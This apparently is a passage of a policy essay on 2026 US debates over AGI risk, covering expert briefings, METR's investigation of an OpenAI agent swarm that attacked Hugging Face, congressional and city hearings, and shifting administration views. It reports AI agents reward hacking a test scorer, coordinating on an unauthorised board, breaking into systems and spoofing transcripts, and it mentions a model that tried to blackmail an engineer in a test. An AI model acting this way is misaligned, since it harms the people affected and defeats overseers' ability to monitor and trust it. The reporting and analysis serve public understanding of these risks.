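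According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026), all four experts agreed that prominent warnings, including Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, were not overstated. Tegmark thought the risk of civilisational collapse from unregulated AI was probably much higher than 20%. Zeng said that today's systems already pose catastrophic risks because people overestimate what the technology understands. Xue called the US–China race an "inaccurate narrative". The audience probably included few sceptics, since Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reported that it consisted largely of congressional staff and progressive activists.

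Broadband Breakfast's account of the 75-minute discussion mentions no questions about funding, although Open Philanthropy had paid for some of Krueger's earlier research. The public objection was to the speakers' nationality, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen criticising Sanders for including scientists from China. According to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, American and Chinese scientists could talk too.

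Xue advises the Chinese state, which would benefit if Americans stopped treating AI as a race, so he has an affiliation even though no lab pays him. But Chan, the Brookings fellow, has no such tie and gave the House a similar account that month.

Sanders's second event was a private briefing for senators on 16 September. His letter inviting them, sent a week earlier and obtained by Axios, cited Coxon's post and promised "some of the leading experts in the world". Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra were due to speak for an hour. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that the schedule included nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, and called Cotra "an independent researcher".

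Sanders billed the briefing as bipartisan, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator there, according to HuffPost Greece, which cited NBC News. The speakers were not under oath. There is no public transcript, and most of what the public knows comes from remarks to reporters. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports that he called the Hugging Face break-in a "little Chernobyl" and said that AI was now designing better AI. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who co-led the House task force on AI, said that humans should control AI and that AI should never control humans.

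Coverage of the September briefing doesn't mention a question about funding either. With no transcript, outsiders can't tell whether a senator asked one.

Two of the three speakers already had links to Sanders. Hinton had agreed in 2023 to advise Sanders, Musk and the White House, and had appeared with Sanders at Georgetown in November 2025. On 15 September, the day before the briefing, Sanders told a conference organised by Tegmark's institute that he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. KPCW's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) describes the event. Hinton had signed the institute's 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. None of this is improper, and all three speakers have held their views for years, but Sanders had chosen people who were likely to support his bill.

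### Six days inside OpenAI

Unlike Hinton and Tegmark, Cotra could tell senators what she had learned inside OpenAI while helping to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working on the company's premises for a total of six days. Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra worked for METR, while Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, and joined as a contractor.

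The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary that within four hours they had found a cheat that worked on every task, and that they then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, a serious problem for anyone who relies on transcripts to find out what an AI system did.

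The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to 7–13 July, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months. OpenAI could also redact the report, but the investigators wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They used AI models similar to the ones under investigation to help read the records, and Wijk said the models' analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning.

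METR took no payment for the work, according to noze. It depends on donations, including about $17 million committed in 2024 by the Audacious Project, a donor group convened by the conference organiser TED. It also accepts in-kind help from labs. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reported that in March 2026 thieves used up $600,000 worth of model credits that a developer had given METR. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood about $20 million in 2021 and 2022. Sacks therefore had some basis for questioning METR's independence.

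But those ties are a weak reason to doubt this report. Any bias from them would most likely have made it too harsh on OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. OpenAI published its own 38-page account at the same time and called the episode the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. It would have had little reason to confirm such an embarrassing story if people with ties to its rival had invented it.

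The limits on METR's access matter more. Kokotajlo told senators that there had been several rogue swarms, including one that seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that METR could study only one incident. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for investigations into what in a model's training causes such behaviour, which it says could take weeks or months. An official can cite the August report with confidence for what the agents did that week, but not for how often such things happen at OpenAI, and still less at Anthropic.

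Cotra kept her own opinions out of the joint report. She called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which she labelled as her personal view. A legislator can quote the report for the facts and the article for her warning.

### Panels with written rules

Sanders could invite whomever he liked. Three international bodies have rules about who can serve and who controls the conclusions.

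| Body | Who chooses the experts | Who controls the text | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Governments nominate an advisory panel, and the chair leads a separate writing team | The chair and writers | Governments and companies can comment on drafts but can't dictate changes |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | The 40 members | Members serve in a personal capacity and disclose conflicts, with no more than two from one country or institution |
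| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | The members | Members must be independent of AI providers and publish their interests |

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI summit that Britain held in 2023. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated someone to advise on it. The British government pays for the report's secretariat, which is based at AISI. The chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the Turing Award with Hinton. In 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, whose early backers included Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. The report's editorial rules protect its text from governments and companies, but LawZero relies on several of the donors whom critics suspect.

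Under the AI Act, members of the EU panel can send the Commission's AI Office a formal alert if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand information from the company or test the model itself. The Act requires members to be independent of AI providers but doesn't mention philanthropic funders, so a grant from Coefficient Giving wouldn't automatically disqualify anyone. The grant would probably appear in the member's public declaration, though, which makes the EU rule tougher than the House's Truth in Testimony form.

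These rules haven't persuaded the US government. The United States declined to endorse the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, and it cast one of the two votes against the members of the UN panel, with 117 countries in favor. An American official who cites either body may avoid the charge of serving Anthropic but be accused of serving foreign governments instead. Congress could still copy the easiest part of the European design and ask every expert, including those at private briefings, for a public list of interests.

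### Who is left to ask

Most people with inside knowledge of the newest models gained it as lab employees. Many of those who study how such models might escape control work for nonprofits that depend on a few donors, or at universities with grants from the same donors, partly because few others would fund the work. Governments spent little on it before 2023. The strict standard could have excluded Cotra, the only speaker at the September briefing who had investigated the incident first-hand, because of METR's free credits.

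The experts also make some of the same arguments. In April Tegmark joked that AI was less regulated than sandwiches, and after the METR report Kokotajlo complained that a corner store faced more safety bureaucracy over a hot sandwich than OpenAI did over a swarm of agents. They may have thought of the comparison separately, or it may be a small case of the common-source problem.

A more damaging objection is that organisers choose experts who agree with them. Suppose 60% of qualified experts would warn if the danger were real and 20% would warn if it weren't. The chance that three experts drawn at random would all warn is then about 22% if the danger is real and 0.8% if it isn't, a 27-fold difference. But an organiser who looks for three worried experts will find them in either case, so their agreement is no evidence of danger.

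AI researchers are divided on the risk. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording of the question. Four respondents drawn at random would all have said so only about 2–7% of the time. Sanders asked his April panel a slightly different question, but all four members agreeing is about what one would expect from a panel he had picked for its concern. An official who invited only sceptics could likewise expect them to agree with one another.

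Selected experts can still be useful, because they bring facts and arguments that listeners can check. Cotra's count of the agents is equally useful whoever invited her. But Hinton's "maybe a year" depends almost entirely on his judgement, and he has misjudged dates before. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years, and hospitals still need radiologists.

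Kokotajlo gave senators a way to check whether a slowdown was real or regulatory capture. If it was real, he said, the trend lines of progress towards automating AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI would bend downwards. The test is a good idea, but most of the measurements come from the labs, and progress can also slow because the research gets harder.

Another remedy is to put a sceptic on the panel. In December 2023 Chuck Schumer's Senate forum on AI risk brought together Bengio, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, and the sceptic Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, published by Schumer's office, collects what the participants submitted. Casado could challenge the others' claims, but he had an interest of his own because his firm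 invests heavily in AI. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who expects AI to spread slowly like earlier technologies, would be a better test of the worried experts' case. The drawback of a mixed panel is that some legislators will treat any disagreement as a reason to wait.

Officials can deal with selection more directly by letting the other side choose some of the witnesses. House rules entitle the minority party to call its own witnesses at committee hearings. No such rule covers a private briefing, but Sanders could have asked Kennedy to name a speaker.

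### How the experts' warnings fared

The charge of serving labs or funders barely touched Hinton. Sacks did make it against METR, but seventeen days after his post, Chris Painter of METR testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by a Republican, Josh Hawley. The September briefing was hurt by a different charge, partisanship. Trump called such warnings a "hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment*. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said that Democrats were trying to politicise the issue. Calling experts with no lab job did nothing to answer that charge, because a left-wing senator had invited them.

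The experts' claims mostly held up when outsiders could check them. OpenAI's own report supported METR's main account, and METR's report confirmed Kokotajlo's complaint about the six days. The forecasts remain untested, including Kokotajlo's estimate of about a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028, though he at least gave a probability and a date.

It is hard to find anyone the September briefing persuaded. Kennedy attended and tried the same day to pass a bill requiring developers to install an emergency "kill switch" in advanced models, but he had already been promoting the bill to reporters the day before. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy refused, thinking another study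 would cause delay. Such a committee could have reduced the selection problem, since both parties would have chosen its witnesses. "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything," Kennedy told Fox News Digital, in remarks that RedState's *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026) reprinted. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September, as planned.

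Coxon seems to have moved more people than the Nobel laureate did. In the days after his post, Ted Cruz, who had once investigated the funding of AI advisers, called the subject "scary stuff" and said he hoped to make progress on a testing bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session of Congress on AI. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, thought that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. The Hugging Face reports had come out two weeks earlier, so the reaction was not all due to Coxon. But legislators who had spent years asking who paid for warnings about AI responded most strongly to a man who had been paid by two labs and had just given up his shares.

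## Confronting the companies, and warnings from former sceptics

Coxon's warning carried weight partly because it had cost him money. Few officials have lab shares to give up, but they can show that they are risking other things. They can attack the labs while warning about AGI, which could lose them the labs' cooperation and any job the labs might have offered. They can also warn against their own earlier position or their own party, which can lose them allies.

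An attack on a lab is good evidence of independence only if a captured official would be unlikely to make it. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a legislator thinks an official is equally likely to be the independent or the captured one from the earlier table. The official's warning then raises the legislator's estimate of the danger from 10% to about 19%. If she has also attacked the labs, and independent officials do so 60% of the time and captured ones 20%, she is three times as likely to be independent as captured, and her warning raises the estimate to 25%. But if the labs don't mind the attacks, so that captured officials make them 50% of the time, the estimate reaches only 20%.

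### Three hearings

Hearings are where officials most often confront companies in public, and three of them treated the labs very differently.

| | House China committee, June 2025 | Senate subcommittee, 30 September 2026 | New York City Council, 5 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab witnesses | Anthropic | None | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| Other main witnesses | Two policy experts | Two AI evaluators, a law professor, a former OpenAI researcher, a security executive | Former lab researchers |
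| Oath | Coverage doesn't say | Yes | Yes |
| Main question | How to beat China safely | Who pays for the damage | Whether companies can measure and control the risk |

A month before the House hearing, leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and two other companies pressed senators for minimal regulation, according to Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025). At the hearing in June, Anthropic's Jack Clark instead asked for tighter export controls and more government testing. He told the committee that "powerful AI", which he likened to a country of geniuses in a data centre, could be built by late 2026 or early 2027.

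Members of both parties asked about the dangers of AI as well as about China. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, raised a test in which an Anthropic model had tried to blackmail an engineer. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that do their own research. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, described a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thezvi reports that one commentator called the hearing the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* focused on the trade-off between safety and speed.

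Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, raised the charge of capture openly. She noted that key members of Anthropic's team had held influential roles at Open Philanthropy and in the Biden administration, and asked how the company managed potential conflicts of interest. Clark replied that Anthropic's goal was to win the race and make reliable technology, and that it employed people of many backgrounds. He didn't mention recusal or any other safeguard. Thezvi, who worries about AI risk, complained that nobody treats lobbying for market share as a conflict of interest. That is a good reason to ask every company Hinson's question, but she was still right to ask Anthropic.

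Clark was also more cautious about recommending rules than about predicting dates. When a member asked whether the government should require some minimum outside verification, he said it was too early and that people first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. A legislator who relied on him would have heard an alarming forecast but no immediate demand on his company.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, took the opposite approach when he chaired the Senate hearing. He invited OpenAI's Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI told Roll Call (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026) that the invitation had arrived on the Friday, five days before the hearing, and that it had held dozens of recent meetings with members of both parties. Those meetings are a poor substitute for testimony because the public can't hear what the company said in them.

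The Hugging Face break-in dominated the hearing. Chris Painter of METR said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test, and that the hack was "just an offshoot" of their larger effort to cheat. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warned of fully automated AI researchers within two years. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos was more measured, saying AI was making attacks on industrial systems faster and easier but not necessarily inventing new ones. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes senators as divided over China, though not strictly along party lines. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, both worried that China wouldn't slow down if America did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that censors the internet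 so heavily would let rogue agents run loose.

Julie Menin, speaker of the New York City Council, said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear at its AI oversight hearing only after the council threatened subpoenas, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Meta had already agreed. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away even after a subpoena, and CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reports that the city is taking legal action. No chief executive came. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests its models for dangers, and OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy staff.

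The session lasted ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. Coxon testified that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said America might be building its own adversary at home. Menin pressed the four company witnesses on the chance of catastrophe and on who would be liable for deaths. She concluded that no company there "can quantify the risk of something cataclysmic happening" and called the answers "troubling at best". City & State, a New York politics magazine, headlined its report *Leading AI companies fail to impress at City Council AI hearing* (McDonough, 2026).

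The missing number is odd because people at Anthropic have given estimates before. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, has put the risk of extinction within a decade at no more than 10%. Neither figure is a measurement, so a witness under oath had reason not to present it as one. But the omission suggests that companies give catastrophe estimates more freely in interviews than when they might have to defend them.

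New York's design was the best of the three for testing what the labs say, since their staff and their critics testified under oath on the same day. The oath probably mattered less than the subpoenas. At the federal level, knowingly lying to a congressional investigation can be a crime even for an unsworn witness. But the council's power is limited, because it was considering ten bills for one city and a lab can train its models elsewhere.

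### Hawley's and Sanders's remedies

By September 2026, an official who warned about AGI often agreed with the labs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs seemed "absurd", and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers urging governments and rivals to impose restraint. An official could still show some independence from the companies by asking for something they didn't want.

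Hawley said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity, and attacked executives for saying that it did while seeking what he described as an antitrust exemption and a role in writing their own rules. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he answered "no, no, no" to those proposals and wanted less "talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us". He doesn't vouch for the labs' message, which protects him from the charge of repeating it and also means he gave hardly any AGI warning of his own. However, Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, noted that Hawley's 9 September letter to Altman, which opened an inquiry into the break-in, used recent warnings about existential risk to strengthen its case.

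The bill he announced on 29 September would make companies liable for recklessly designing agents and users liable for recklessly deploying them. Prosecutors could also charge companies that know their agents are capable of crimes and fail to build reasonable safeguards. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, is his partner on the proposal.

Hawley summed up his principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". That describes strict liability, where a company pays for the harm its product does even if it was careful. His bill is narrower because it requires recklessness, which is much harder to prove. Paul Ohm, the law professor, told senators that state negligence and product-liability law might already apply to the companies, and those claims generally require less proof than recklessness. He recommended strict liability where agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.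 The criminal part of Hawley's plan may therefore be the most likely to worry a lab, although Ohm warned that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written for human beings.

Some conservatives thought the plan went too far. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compared it to making a carmaker pay for a bank robbery because the robbers drove off in one of its cars. The comparison fits cases where a criminal misuses a model, but not the Hugging Face attack, which no user had ordered.

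Hawley also backs an earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. Blumenthal wrote to Altman on the same day as Hawley. His letter (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026) accused OpenAI of restricting independent auditing and of changes that made GPT-6 Astra harder to audit.

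Bernie Sanders wants to go much further, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. It would be very hard to argue that the ban serves OpenAI, which is trying to build superintelligence. In early December, Sanders told the Senate that it was "insane" to continue building a technology that experts say we cannot control, and that AI development should be considered a national emergency.

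Both men attacked technology companies before the autumn's warnings, so their hostility can look like an agenda of its own. In 2025 Hawley chaired a hearing on chatbots that harm children, at which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined to testify, according to his office's *ICYMI*. In February 2026 Sanders spoke at Stanford University at an event titled "Who Controls the Future of AI: Oligarchs or the People?" Their records make it unlikely that a lab put them up to anything. But a critic can reply that they would have gone after the industry whether or not AI was dangerous. Attacking it does them little harm with their own supporters, though it hurts Hawley in Washington, where his position on regulation puts him at odds with Trump and most Republican senators.

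### The Trump officials who grew alarmed

A warning from a former sceptic ought to be more persuasive than one from Sanders. In spring 2026 several such warnings appeared to come from the Trump administration. JD Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris. David Sacks had complained of a "doomer industrial complex", and Michael Kratsios of a "general atmosphere of fear" in international efforts to govern AI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had said that officials used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

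Then Anthropic announced Mythos. By May the White House was discussing a formal government review of new models before release, an idea close to the Biden order that Trump had revoked on his first day back in office. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to let about 120 companies use Mythos, up from roughly 50, citing security and the government's own access. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, described the mood as "something that resembles a mild panic". In June Lutnick, who had promised to free innovators from such standards, signed the letter that led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

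Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became the most prominent of the alarmed officials, though he had been more enthusiastic about AI than dismissive of it. In August 2025, he said that AI was about to take off and that the Federal Reserve should be taking its potential into account, according to Axios' *Bessent* (2025). By April 2026, he was meeting Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, and the heads of the largest banks to discuss the risks from Mythos. That month, he told the Wall Street Journal that AI would define people's lives across the board in "a year, maybe 18 months", according to an excerpt in Climateer Investing's *U.S. Treasury Secretary Bessent On A.I* (2026).

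Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, traces Bessent's concern to banks' warnings that advanced models could expose critical systems such as Fedwire. This Federal Reserve network moved more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. Few private alternatives exist, and none can carry all the traffic. Bessent then steered the administration away from its hands-off approach and helped shape the June order on voluntary testing.

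The banks help Bessent's case because they are a different source from the labs, but they have interests too. They have also warned that more nonbanks with direct access to the payment systems could put them at risk, and tighter access would suit the banks. Their fear of Mythos in particular depended on the capabilities of Anthropic's model, which the British government's tests broadly supported.

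Bessent's change of tone apparently did him very little harm. The June order gave the Treasury a new cybersecurity clearinghouse, and he now describes himself as "one of the point people on our AI policy". Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* says colleagues had once considered Lutnick out of favour, and that the export controls restored his standing. The most persuasive official in the earlier table warned against her own interest, whereas by May, alarm about Mythos helped an official's career in the administration. The officials had also all been reacting to the same model, so the common-source problem applies here too.

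Bessent's earlier statements helped protect him from the charge that he served AI companies, but the administration's quarrel with Anthropic protected him at least as much. Few people would believe that a cabinet member was Anthropic's agent when his own administration had blacklisted the company. The main complaint in the press came from Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who reportedly thought the Treasury had become too involved. A determined critic could still have argued that Bessent was captured, since Amazon, an Anthropic investor, brought its safety complaint to him and he had helped reopen communication between the White House and Anthropic.

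### Trump's dismissal and Bessent's attack on the labs

These efforts didn't stop President Trump from dismissing the warnings. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and mocked Amodei for pretending to be a "perfect little angel". He also called warnings of doom a hoax.

Bessent's emphasis changed too. On 21 September he told CNBC the government would not give the labs a "liability shield", and that they could slow down whenever they wanted. He said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers, not* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent accused the labs of predicting a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking to escape liability. Amodei's essay that month suggested that government support was needed to coordinate safety standards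 and make them legally binding, which is different from asking to escape liability.

On 3 October, Bessent compared chief executives who ask for regulation to the film murderer Hannibal Lecter on Axios' show, as if they were saying "stop me before I kill again". HotNews.ro's *Secretarul Trezoreriei SUA îi compară pe șefii din AI cu Hannibal Lecter* adds that he praised the labs in the same interview as very cooperative. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also said America could not lose its lead to China and that "alarmism without solutions" was not leadership.

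These attacks show less independence than their tone suggests. Bessent insulted the executives but left them with a voluntary accord, which many of them could accept. His refusal to limit their liability would cost them more, although it only preserves current law. He had also discussed rogue agents with China's vice premier in September, and the United States planned to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents, though Trump had said only days earlier that he didn't want an AI safety deal with China. So Bessent kept acting on some of the danger while publicly blaming the people who warned about it. Sacks, who had mocked AI fears more harshly, was still accusing Anthropic in September.

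### Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in

Mythos probably explains Bessent's conversion, since it alarmed banks and several agencies at once, without any official having to persuade them. The break-in can't be the cause, because it happened three months after he changed his mind. This weakens the case for former sceptics as messengers, because a sceptic who is converted by a model that everybody else can see adds little beyond the model itself.

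For Congress, the break-in is a strong rival explanation. Senators of both parties questioned OpenAI about it in early September (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). A month earlier, Representative Greg Casar and 18 other House Democrats had cited the hacking incidents in a letter asking for public hearings at which the labs' chief executives would testify under oath (reported by Common Dreams). Hawley disliked AI companies before the break-in, but his liability bill and his hearing both drew on the incident.

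Even after the break-in, and with the agents' messages in evidence, most Republicans on Hawley's own subcommittee still stressed competition with China. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat, wanted binding rules, and Blumenthal said companies could choose to stop being "morally bound" by the White House accord. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

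### Congress in early December 2026

Congress had still passed no law setting safety rules for the most advanced models. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, reported several bills and discussion drafts, some bipartisan, but no consensus on which ideas would reach a final text. The leading proposals were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting, transparency rules and a "kill switch" for some companies' systems. Legislators had not decided whether federal rules should override state ones, or whether the Senate needed a new committee on AI.

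The labs were divided too. In September, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. Officials could have been accused of serving OpenAI if they backed the talks, or Anthropic if they opposed them.

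Democrats will control both chambers in January. Bills that haven't passed by then will lapse, so Hawley and Sanders will have to reintroduce theirs. Hawley will lose his subcommittee chair, and the House Democrats who wanted chief executives to testify under oath will be able to call them. Trump can veto what they pass, and he has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's CSET suggested that Democrats look for overlap with the framework the White House published in March, which covers subjects such as child protection and electricity prices. That would make a bill easier for Trump to sign, but those subjects have little to do with AGI. Public opinion may help the Democrats, since 64% of Americans in a September poll by AP and the research group NORC thought AI was developing too fast.

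### How the attacks and conversions fared

The charge of serving labs or funders did not stick to any of these officials. At the House hearing, it was made against Clark, the company's witness. Hawley's critics called his plan bad for innovation, and Cairncross thought Bessent's department was overstepping. The first complaint is about policy and the second is about jurisdiction, and neither suggests that anyone paid for a warning.

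The claims held up less well when checked. OpenAI has confirmed the main facts of the break-in that Hawley relied on. But his letter also said that the company had "redacted many important details", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. The outside investigators had found the redactions unimportant, with noted exceptions. Bessent's claim that the labs wanted a liability shield doesn't match Amodei's essay. His forecast of a year to 18 months runs out in October 2027, and the period in which Clark expected powerful AI has already begun. Neither man defined his terms precisely enough to make his forecast easy to score.

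The June order is the best example of action from outside the warner's camp, because an administration that had sneered at testing adopted a voluntary version of it. That happened mostly because of Mythos and the banks, whose worry Bessent took to the White House. Hawley has Democratic partners in Murphy and Blumenthal, but he didn't win over most of his own party's members on the subcommittee. Menin got three labs to testify, and she says she did it by threatening them with subpoenas.
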